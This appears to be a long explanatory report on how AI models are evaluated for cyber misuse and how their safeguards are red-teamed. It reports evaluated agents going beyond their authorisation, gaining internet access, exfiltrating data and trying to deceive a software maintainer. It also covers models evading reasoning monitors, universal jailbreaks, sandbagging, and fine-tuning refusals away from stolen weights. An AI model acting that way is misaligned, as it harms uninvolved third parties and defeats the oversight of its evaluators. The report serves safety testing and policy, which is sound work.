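AISI has tightened controls on internet access in its cyber ranges. It already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, but cyber testing had been an exception. Under the policy it set out in August, staff have to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default.

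AISI has also added monitoring designed to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen during an evaluation. In July, general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began, and data had left by then.

Test designers also now have to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond what it is authorised to do, and limit in advance how far it could get. AISI promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route, which should remove one of the pressures present in July.

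Live monitoring is probably the least certain of these protections. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, although largely in tests that instructed them to do so. Help Net Security reports that AISI expects sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. Tight network limits don't depend on a monitor recognising what a model is doing, but the Hugging Face incident began with a flaw in such a limit.

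OpenAI has gone further than AISI by barring internet access during the training of its most capable models. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company halted training and evaluation of these models after another agent gained limited internet access in September, and resumed training on 1 October. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

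### What a closed test can miss

A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and study a target's suppliers. If testers take these options away, a model may fail at something it could do in an attacker's hands. Testing offline matters much less when the model passes. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports on Zero Energy, an AISI cyber range that ran with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. The two Astra results show that these models can take over a simulated company network without internet access, although a set-up error gave them more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret, because the test can't show whether it would have succeeded with online help.

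The loss of realism therefore matters most when a developer wants to use a model's failure on a test to justify lighter safeguards. Offline tests are also more accurate in one respect, since a model can't succeed by finding a walkthrough on the internet.

A fully simulated test may be unrealistic, because a language model playing the maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. The model under test may also notice that the situation isn't real. Hiding that from a model is difficult even in an ordinary sandbox. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite initial countermeasures.

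There is some middle ground between a sealed test and the open internet. Diario TI describes a proposal to test in stages, starting with simulated networks and copies of online services, then moving to monitored environments with decoy data and authorised destinations. Testers would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for actions. Copies of the sites that agents use most would recover much of what an offline test loses, but someone has to build them and keep them current.

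It's also risky to tell a model that everything around it is simulated. If the statement is false, as it was in Anthropic's cases, the model may treat a real company as a legitimate target.

### Should evaluators meet the standards they apply to developers?

An evaluator may run the same model that a developer's customers use, but with fewer safeguards. Like any victim of the hospital gang, the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part. AISI also failed to revisit its decision on internet access. Capability thresholds at AI companies are meant to prevent this kind of failure by triggering new precautions when a model reaches a new level of ability.

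Evaluators have to switch off some of a developer's safeguards to do their work, but they can meet the same standard of care by other means. Siddik argues that the test environment is part of the security boundary, and proposes that evaluators list every tool, credential and outside connection, test the connections before a run, keep full records, and decide beforehand who can pause the test and who must notify victims. SC Media argues that contracts should cover the evaluator's infrastructure as well as the test, so that a customer can learn months later whether its runs passed through a faulty configuration.

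US agencies have begun to apply the same expectations to both groups. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these include allowing network access only to listed destinations, bringing in outside auditors, starting or resuming a test only when senior leaders accept the risk, and reporting near misses. The practices are voluntary and, according to Shepparton News, so are the agreements that give AISI access to the developers' models.

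Making such standards compulsory could drive out university groups and small non-profits, which can't call on national cyber security experts as a government institute can. Developers would then do more of the testing of their own models. Shared, well-secured test facilities would reduce that risk, though the fault at Irregular suggests that outsiders would need to inspect those facilities too. AISI has said it intends to have METR independently review its July incident, which is the kind of scrutiny evaluators ask developers to accept.

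## How are the safeguards around a deployed model tested?

In a safeguard evaluation, testers act as attackers like the hospital gang, try to get help the developer means to withhold, and record how much work it takes. They first need a list of the protections in place.

### The layers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the protections that an imaginary developer might use. The table combines its list with the layers in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

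| Layer | What it is meant to stop | What the hospital gang would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Open requests for harmful help | The model declines to write the exploit |
| Input and output classifiers | Harmful requests and answers that get past the model's own training | A separate program blocks the exploit before the gang sees it |
| Monitoring across conversations | Harmful work split into innocent-looking pieces | The system connects a week of questions about the same remote-access software |
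| Identity checks | Anonymous use, and a quick return after a ban | The gang has to prove who it is to open an account |
| Account bans | Repeated attempts | The gang loses its account after several suspicious requests |
| Patching | Reuse of a known jailbreak | A prompt that worked on Monday fails on Tuesday |
| Restricted access | Use of the most dangerous abilities by strangers | The gang never gets the version that helps with advanced hacking |

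Each layer can catch what another misses. A prompt that gets the model to answer may still trigger a classifier, which is trained separately. GPT-5.6 Sol also has classifiers that check the model's output as it is generated and can stop an answer partway through.

Testers have to attack the layers of safeguards together, because multiplying the results of separate tests can underestimate how many attacks get through. If one attack in ten got past the refusals and one in ten got past the classifiers, multiplying would suggest that one in a hundred gets past both, but that assumes the two layers fail independently. Attackers look for prompts that defeat both at once, so the true figure could be much higher.

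Safeguards can also differ between users. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A tester with an unflagged account may therefore face weaker safeguards than a flagged customer.

### AISI's five steps

The AI Security Institute's paper *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that together form a procedure, and comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

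The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. Most companies have a usage policy that forbids customers from doing things like malicious cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute recommends rewriting this as a requirement on the system, so that "users may not" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to". It also recommends that the developer name the threat actors it has in mind and any assumptions it is making. Clymer and colleagues, for example, define their threat actor as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. That description is specific enough for a tester to use. It would exclude a state and might exclude the hospital gang too, depending on how much practice its members have had.

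Next, the developer writes a plan that lists every safeguard and its purpose. The institute classes refusal training and classifiers as system safeguards, identity checks and bans as access safeguards, and patching as a maintenance safeguard. It accepts that a developer needn't share every commercially sensitive detail with everyone involved.

The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards work. It can hire a red team, a group of people who attack the whole system or one part of it on the developer's behalf. It can also run the system on existing sets of harmful requests, or use other AI systems to generate attacks. The institute considers it important to involve outsiders in this step, either to collect evidence themselves or to check the developer's.

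New jailbreaks keep appearing, so evidence from launch day goes out of date. The fourth step is therefore a plan to repeat the assessment at regular intervals and improve the tests as methods improve.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The institute sees value in letting third parties criticise this justification and in publishing a version with sensitive parts removed.

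The procedure requires a developer to say beforehand what its tests are supposed to show, which makes it harder to run a few tests and declare itself satisfied. It doesn't set a pass mark, so two developers could follow all five steps and still disagree about whether six hours of expert effort is enough. The AI Security Institute later described choosing the measure and threshold as a key challenge, and backed Clymer and colleagues' attempt to convert effort into an estimate of risk.

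### What should testers measure?

The easiest thing to measure is how often a model gives a harmful answer to someone who isn't trying to trick it. OpenAI's test for this uses conversations drawn from real use and is built around cases that its existing models handled badly, so failures are more common in it than in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided forbidden output in 98.7% of the test's cases about non-violent crime and 93.4% of those about violent crime.

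To estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break policy in ordinary use, OpenAI had it write a new final reply to past conversations with GPT-5.5. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 replies in every 100,000 would break its harassment policy. When it checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. The method is good for forecasting what ordinary customers will see, but it doesn't help much with the hospital gang, which would try something else after the first refusal.

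Measuring how often attacks succeed comes closer to testing the safeguards. OpenAI's jailbreak tests use strategies that adapt to the model's replies over a whole conversation. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But the figure depends heavily on which attacks are in the set. A developer could raise its score by adding a hundred weak attacks, without changing the model.

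Expert time is easier to relate to a real attacker, who also has limited time. Clymer and colleagues have each member of the red team work through a collection of harmful requests that specialists wrote to represent a path to harm. For each person, they then plot requests fulfilled against hours spent getting round the safeguards. Each response scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it is as helpful as the pre-mitigation model's answer. If the curve is still near zero after several weeks, most novices would probably have given up by then.

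The remaining measure is how long the developer takes to repair a weakness. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to cover newly discovered jailbreaks. If the overall risk is on course to exceed its limit, the developer allows itself a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. A month may be fast enough if an attack takes many months to prepare, but would be much too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Repair time can also understate the exposure, because attackers may have been using the weakness before the developer heard of it. OpenAI's announcement of the safeguards for Astra included a promise of a round-the-clock response programme, but no deadline for repairs.

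### How one bypass can outweigh a thousand failed attacks

Suppose the hospital gang needs answers to 50 questions, and testers try 1,000 attacks on each of two systems. On the first system, 50 attacks succeed, and each gets a single question answered. On the second, only one attack succeeds, but its wording works with any question. The success rates are 5% and 0.1%, so the second system looks fifty times stronger.

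The second system is weaker against the gang. Once someone finds a working attack, the gang can get all 50 answers with 50 messages, and it can use an attack that somebody else has posted online. On the first system, the gang would have to start again with every question, averaging 20 attempts each, and would probably lose its account before it finished.

Security researchers call an attack like this a universal jailbreak. It works on a given model across a wide range of harmful requests, with little or no extra effort for each one. On a curve of requests against hours, a universal jailbreak appears as a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump. An average success rate hides that jump, so many red teams now look specifically for universal jailbreaks.

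An attacker who keeps trying can get past safeguards that stop most attempts. Raconteur reports that AISI tested 22 anonymised models in an exercise with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable. If each of those behaviours came from a separate attempt, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, if each try were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 20 tries and a 97% chance within 100. Real attempts aren't independent, and a ban may stop the attacker early, so the calculation mainly shows how much the attacker's chance of success depends on whether the developer lets them keep trying.

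### Choosing and paying the attackers

If a red team is less skilled or less determined than real attackers, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a developer to hire contractors with a proven record of getting round safeguards, who should on average be better at it than the novices they stand in for. They also want to include participants in a public competition, because a more varied group will try a wider range of approaches.

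The developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the amount of harmful help they obtain, while contestants earn money only if they succeed. No tester should own shares in the developer or stand to gain much from the model's release, because finding a serious flaw in the safeguards could delay a launch that would make them richer. Contractors also get bored, so the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest.

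OpenAI has used a similar scheme. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT 5.5* that the company opened a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks to researchers who had applied or been invited. Selecting participants reduces the chance of giving a criminal useful practice, but it makes the group less like the public that will eventually attack the model.

The red team should have at least the same resources as the attackers it represents. In Clymer and colleagues' example, its members can use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and they know as much about the safeguards as an outsider could learn. They can tackle the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. They can also have an answer scored as often as every five minutes, while the hospital gang would have to find out for itself whether the model's advice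 was any good. These allowances make the test harder for the safeguards to pass, so the developer can have more confidence in a good result.

Government testers may get access that an outside criminal would not have. OpenAI has given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors, and has switched off some protections so that AISI could attack one part at a time. AISI therefore probably needs less time to break the safeguards than the same experts would from outside, although a released model also faces many more people for much longer.

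Clymer and colleagues warn against training the safeguards on the red team's attempts during the evaluation, because the safeguards may learn to recognise those people's habits. The team would then find the system harder and harder to break, while an attacker with a different approach might still get through quickly. Clymer and colleagues make an exception for patching that the developer would also carry out after release, since real attackers would face that too.

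OpenAI checks that Astra still resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which is a sensible way to avoid reintroducing old weaknesses. Passing that check doesn't show that the model resists new attacks. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attack systems.

### Why test bans separately?

An account ban can be a strong safeguard against a patient attacker, but it undermines a red-team exercise. If the system keeps banning testers, they spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results vary more from one tester to the next.

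Clymer and colleagues solve this by splitting the work between two red teams. In the main evaluation, instead of banning testers, the system tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, so they still have a reason to avoid suspicion. The second team sets the size of that penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and back into the service. Testers can't try illegal methods, so experts have to estimate how much time those would save a criminal.

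Suppose a tester needs 10 hours to find a working jailbreak and would have lost four accounts to bans in that time. If replacing each account takes 5 hours, the recorded effort is 30 hours, and bans account for two-thirds of it. If a criminal can buy a replacement account in 10 minutes, the total falls to under 11 hours. The value of bans therefore depends almost entirely on how good the identity checks are, and a developer that lets people sign up with any email address shouldn't claim much credit for them.

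Patching raises a different problem. A real attacker may benefit from only a few answers a day because they spend the rest of the day acting on them, so a patch every 24 hours can cut off most of a long project. But a red-team member with a universal jailbreak could collect every answer in the test before the first patch. To correct for this, Clymer and colleagues run the patching process every 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests (three in their example), whichever comes first.

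When jailbreaks are rare, the main evaluation may contain too few of them to show whether patching works. One suggestion is to make several variations of each jailbreak found and give them to different testers. This shows whether a patch fixes the underlying weakness or only blocks one wording.

### How long do the experts need?

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that its testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. However, the effort required has changed a great deal. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one with a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours to break the later one with a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

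In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported a more recent test, in which AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This doesn't show that safeguards had weakened since the earlier 7-hour result, because the two tests covered different subjects and AISI had often found jailbreaks much easier to discover outside biology. Six hours may well have been an improvement for cyber misuse, but one result isn't enough to tell.

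Both figures also come from single searches, so luck affects them. One expert might find a weakness in the first hour that another would miss for a week. Clymer and colleagues combine the curves from a whole team for this reason, and keep the search going for months after release.

Automated searches can try many more attacks than a handful of people can. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI searched it for universal jailbreaks using computing time equivalent to over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. This is good evidence of effort, but judging the safeguards' strength requires knowing how many weaknesses remained and how severe they were.

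Protection is also very uneven. UK AISI found that some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. Within a single system, safeguards against biological misuse could be far stronger than the others, and some harmful requests were answered without any jailbreak. A developer's strong result for biology is therefore very little evidence of how its model would respond to the hospital gang. Models whose weights are public are even harder to protect.

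More capable models aren't reliably better protected. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the developer's effort in building and testing defences matters most. A more capable model may sometimes be easier to attack, because it can understand disguised requests that the weaker program monitoring it cannot.

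### Is the help as good after a bypass?

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still get less help than the helpful-only version of the model would give. The trick used to get past them could make the model's answers worse or force the attacker to piece together fragments from several conversations. If so, the helpful-only version's capability score would overstate the help the attacker gets.

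AISI's results suggest that developers shouldn't count on this. AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But its experts set out to find attacks of that quality and kept working until they had them. An attack that took less effort to develop might produce much worse answers. The hours AISI reports are best read as the time needed to get nearly full help, and someone willing to accept poor help might need less.

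A test that only counts whether the model complied can't distinguish between these cases. AISI warns that in its own comparison of 10 minutes with 7 hours, compliance didn't establish that the information was accurate or that a novice could use it. Clymer and colleagues propose grading each response against the pre-mitigation model's answer, which addresses accuracy but doesn't show whether a novice could use the information.

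A drop in quality would also hurt some attackers more than others. The hospital gang can test an exploit, see that it fails, and ask again, while a novice following bad advice about cell culture may lose weeks before noticing the mistake.

### What does blocking cost everyone else?

A system that refused every request would pass any jailbreak test, so robustness figures mean little without measuring how often the safeguards block legitimate users.

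Wrongful blocks can easily outnumber correct ones because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly blocking one harmless request in a thousand. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests, more than ten for every malicious one it catches. In cyber security, many of the harmless requests it blocks will come from defenders, since a hospital's security team and the gang attacking it may ask almost the same question about the same remote-access software. AISI notes that where a capability has few legitimate uses, its misuse may be easier to block without also blocking harmless requests, which could be one reason biological safeguards are ahead.

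OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. The additional blocks could fall mainly on attackers or on defenders, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder benign users. It lets blocked users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry the request on a less capable model. This is a reasonable compromise for a student, but a defender whose attackers have a stronger model may need one too. Hugging Face's investigators ran into this kind of wrongful block after the July attack.

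OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Two days earlier, however, OpenAI had warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wanted, and could slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no direct connection to cyber security. Both statements can be true if the model itself has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones while the systems around it interrupt more people. Neither announcement gives the rate at which harmless work gets blocked, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra protection hinders defenders.

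OpenAI serves defenders mainly through restricted access. It gave a small group of testers Astra's advanced cyber abilities first and plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Approved defenders get fewer refusals, but a small hospital's IT contractor may wait a long time for approval. Restricted access also makes it more important to test the identity checks, because a criminal who took over an approved account would face weaker safeguards than an ordinary customer.

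## Why can either test mislead on its own?

A safeguard evaluation can give almost the same result for two models that would differ greatly in danger if an attacker removed their safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* using Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. As a rough measure of how much dangerous help a user could get, they multiplied each model's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. With Meta's safeguards in place, every size but one scored below 0.05. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, but most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, so the score barely changed. When the researchers removed the refusals, compliance rose to as much as 95%. At that rate, the smallest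 model would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81. Anyone who saw only the results with safeguards would have concluded that the larger models were no more dangerous than the smaller ones.

A capability evaluation can mislead just as much, because two models may be equally capable in chemistry while one refuses most dangerous requests and the other answers half of them. Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported such a pair in March 2025 and used it to argue that developers should publish the results of both tests.

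Few developers at the time published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude but didn't say how often they refused, while Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Meta summed up its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse in one sentence, without saying whether the safeguards were on. Newer laws, such as California's SB 53, put more emphasis on transparency.

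### The four combinations

Bowen and colleagues sort models by whether they have dangerous capabilities and whether they refuse dangerous requests. The table shows what each combination implies for hosting the model, which keeps it on the developer's computers, and for releasing its weights.

| What the tests find | Hosted service | Releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, refuses | Probably safe | Probably safe |
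| Harmless, complies | May be safe | May be safe |
| Dangerous, refuses | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Dangerous, complies | Unsafe until the safeguards improve | Unsafe |

Whether releasing a model's weights is unsafe depends only on its capability. People who download the model can train its refusals away, so those refusals do little to limit what they can do with it. For a hosted service, the capability and refusal results both matter, and they call for different responses.

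Suppose the hospital gang asks a harmless but compliant model for an exploit. The model tries to help, but its code doesn't work. Nobody is hurt, but the developer's refusal training has failed. A developer that tested only capability would release the model without learning this, and the next model may write code that works.

If the model is dangerous but refuses, the gang gets nothing from its first request, though a single jailbreak may be enough to get a working exploit. Bowen and colleagues would allow a restricted hosted service but would not give outsiders access to the weights. They want highly reliable safeguards before customers can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. They also want the developer to spend money on preventing theft.

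The scheme's weakness is that it relies on whether a model refuses requests. A model can refuse every plain request and still comply with a jailbreaking prompt, so its place in the table could change once somebody publishes one that works. Bowen and colleagues partly address this by recommending a separate test of how easily adversaries can get round the safeguards, but their own demonstration didn't include such a test.

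### A demonstration on four models

The demonstration covered o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since overtaken. Bowen and colleagues had no access to helpful-only versions, which lack safeguards, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. These questions are mild enough that the models almost never refused them, so the public version's score could stand in for the helpful-only version's.

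To measure compliance, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests of the kind someone building a chemical weapon might make. They gave each model the 39 requests that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, then used an automated grader to check whether the model complied.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Verdict if 60% accuracy is too high | Verdict if up to 80% is acceptable |
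|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Dangerous, refuses | Harmless, refuses |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% | Dangerous, complies | Harmless, complies |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Harmless, refuses | Harmless, refuses |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Harmless, refuses | Harmless, refuses |

The same models with the same answers can lead to different deployment decisions depending on the limit. With the limit at 60%, OpenAI should not have deployed GPT-4o in any form until it had better safeguards. With the limit at 80%, GPT-4o was acceptable to deploy, and its poor refusals were a problem to fix before the next model. For o1, the 60% limit allows a hosted service but rules out releasing the weights. Under the 80% limit, releasing the weights would also be defensible by the logic of the four combinations.

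So the choice of limit matters a great deal, but the researchers had no evidence for the ones they used. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes both the 60% limit and the 20% limit for compliance as arbitrary, and calls the study a proof of concept. To justify a limit, researchers would have to connect a score with what some attacker could do. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to do this for hacking. Testers give the same tasks to people at different skill levels, working without the model, and record each group's scores. If the model would let a non-expert score like a trainee security professional, it is over the limit. The chemistry study had no such comparison, so it can't show whether a person with a model that scores 75% is any closer to a weapon than a person with one that scores 55%.

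The compliance test was also small. If a model answers 5 of 39 requests, and the requests are a fair sample of what an attacker might ask, its true compliance rate could be from roughly 5% to 27%. That range includes the 20% limit, so the test can't establish that o1, Claude or Gemini was below it. GPT-4o's result is more secure, because 20 answers out of 39 would give a range of about 35% to 67%, well above the limit and the other three models. Dombrowski and colleagues later wrote a much larger set of 1,111 dangerous questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, but tested it on only two families of models, whose safeguards were fairly basic.

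Bowen and colleagues' tests on Llama models give mixed support to using multiple-choice questions as a stand-in. They trained several models on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers to approximate helpful-only versions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on the chemistry questions both before and after this training, so refusals had not been lowering its score. But the altered model answered only 15% of the open-ended questions correctly, although it refused just 8%. A model's ability to pick the right answer from four options may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can answer an attacker's questions. The researchers trust the open-ended figure less than the multiple-choice one, partly because the automated grader makes mistakes.

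The most serious limitation is that the researchers made only plain requests, so we can learn little from their results about an attacker who looks for a jailbreak. An attacker may not even need a jailbreak, since one plain request in eight was answered, and that refusal rate is hardly strong.

The study's main point doesn't depend on these numbers being exact. o1 and GPT-4o had nearly the same chemistry scores, but the gap in their compliance is too wide to be due to chance. A reader with only the capability results would have treated the two models as equally risky to offer to the public.

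### If a model can't do the harm, why test its safeguards?

Bowen and colleagues discuss the objection to their proposal that developers test models to show they are acceptably safe, and one sound argument is enough for that. On this view, if a model can't help anyone make a weapon, it makes no difference whether it refuses to try, so the developer can stop testing.

Safety researchers call this an inability argument, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what it has to establish. To show that a model can't help the hospital gang, testers list the ways the gang could use the model if nothing restricted it. For each one, they choose a safe stand-in task, such as exploiting a planted flaw, that the model would have to manage before it could help with the real thing. They then train the model on human demonstrations of the task. Even if it still fails, the developer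 has to defend three more claims: that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that the model won't gain the ability while it is on sale, and that the testers are about as good as the gang at thinking of ways to use it.

Goemans and colleagues work this out in detail for cyberattacks. To keep the task manageable, they start with the least demanding way to cause serious harm. They reason that if a model can't raise a non-expert to the level of a trainee, it is unlikely to enable anything harder. This covers gains in skill but not in volume, and they leave larger and more frequent attacks for further work. A model could let a gang attack forty hospitals in the time it used to spend on one, without making any member more skilled.

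An inability argument is convincing when the model is far from being able to do the dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is so weak that no likely improvement in tools or prompts would make it a threat, and testing its safeguards before release would have been wasted effort. To show that a stronger model is also far from dangerous, developers can test it on easier versions of the task. A model that can't exploit a simple planted flaw is further from attacking a hospital than one that exploits simple flaws but fails on difficult ones. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used the same idea for AI research, ruling out the dangerous ability if a model lacked a less advanced one.

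The margin between a model's test results and the threshold for dangerous capability shrinks as models improve. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, such arguments work well for systems of low capability, but confidence in them should fall as results approach the threshold. Small doubts about the tasks, the threshold or the model's effort then matter, because an error in any of them could mean the model has already crossed it. For cyberattacks, the leading developers have no margin left. GPT-6 Astra took over the institute's simulated company network in every run that reached the end, so an argument that it can't help attackers would fail at the first step.

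The argument can also fail because its logic is wrong, even when the model performs as badly as the developer reports. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an example, although it concerns scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) rather than misuse. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. The company reasoned that a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests indicated that Gemini didn't have both.

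DeepMind's safety argument relied on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Six outside reviewers, working about a day a week for three months, found little support for the idea that severe harm requires stealth. They pointed to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody had hidden anything. If a single approved change can do that much damage, a model's failure at stealth tests is weak evidence that it is safe. The reviewers also wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would make the argument invalid, because the argument depended on the model lacking certain abilities and the company was working to improve some of them. They could find these problems only because DeepMind had published its reasoning, which few developers had done in such detail.

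A misuse case could fail in the same way if the testers chose the wrong bottleneck. A model that can't write exploits could still be useful to a gang that buys an exploit and needs help only with navigating the network.

Bowen and colleagues answer the objection on different grounds. They accept that one argument may be enough to justify a release, but think tests should also help developers and governments plan. Refusals that fail on a harmless model are a useful warning before a dangerous one arrives. This is a good reason to run a quick refusal test on every model, but a weaker reason to have experts spend months attacking the safeguards of a model far below any threshold, because the developer will probably have rebuilt those safeguards by the time they matter.

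### How much does a failed test prove?

Every inability argument relies on a model failing at something. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agree that a capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do. But they argue that no number of failures sets an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have got the best out of the model.

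Their main evidence is a set of tests of GPT-4 Turbo. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, the model exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. Google researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, in a project called Naptime, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. If a developer had set its limit at 20%, the first result would have seemed to leave a fourfold margin, while the second would have far exceeded the limit even though the model hadn't changed.

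Barnett and Thiergart think a test that finds no dangerous use could be informative about misuse only if testers are better than attackers at finding such uses, which is a demanding condition. Testers can use a helpful-only version of the model and fine-tune it for the dangerous task, which an outsider with an ordinary account can't do. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state, which may have specialists and data that nobody outside knows about. Goemans and colleagues make a similar point about private collections of software flaws, which a state could use to train a stolen or public model better than the testers did.

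Bowen and colleagues reply that users of capability test results should treat them as lower bounds and leave a safety margin. They add that doubts about the tests make running them more important, because people need some idea of the worst case. Barnett and Thiergart also recommend conservative limits, so the two sides agree on much of what a developer should do, but they disagree about how far to rely on evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart don't want evaluations to be the main basis for policy or the only trigger for precautions. They point out that a dangerous ability might appear without the milder one developers expect to see first.

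The reply is adequate when the margin is wide and the attacker is weak, as with GPT-2 and the hospital gang. Closer to the threshold, nobody knows how wide the margin should be. The Naptime result was a fourteenfold increase, and few developers would accept a limit fourteen times stricter than the one they thought was right. The problem has persisted in newer models. AISI's 2026 tests lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold just by giving them more tokens, although Barnett and Thiergart had thought later models might need fewer special tools to bring out their abilities. A developer whose model falls a little short of a threshold should therefore assume that someone will push it past the threshold.

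A model's failures would be even less informative if it were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The usual remedy is to train the model on demonstrations, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this only works where people can supply examples, and nobody can demonstrate an attack method that humans haven't discovered.

### Could strong safeguards make capability results unnecessary?

A developer who finds capability tests too hard to interpret might skip them, assume the model is dangerous, and rely on protections that work however capable it is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example of this approach. Because the model in the example might underperform on purpose, any statement about its abilities carries an error that nobody can measure. The safety case therefore relies on physical safeguards and on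 inspecting the code the model produces, neither of which requires an estimate of its ability. This design is sensible for an agent working in a controlled space, but the example excludes deliberate misuse and assumes that people in the workspace follow the rules.

A test of a model's defences can mislead if the model's weights are stolen. Suppose someone copies the weights of a hosted model and sells them to the hospital gang. The classifiers, monitoring and account bans remain on the developer's computers. The refusals are part of the stolen file, but fine-tuning can remove them. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on their 55 harmful requests, its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful prompts fell from 99% to zero, while its chemistry score fell only from 54% to 52%. After fine-tuning the stolen model, the gang would have something close to the helpful-only model, which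 only the capability evaluation describes.

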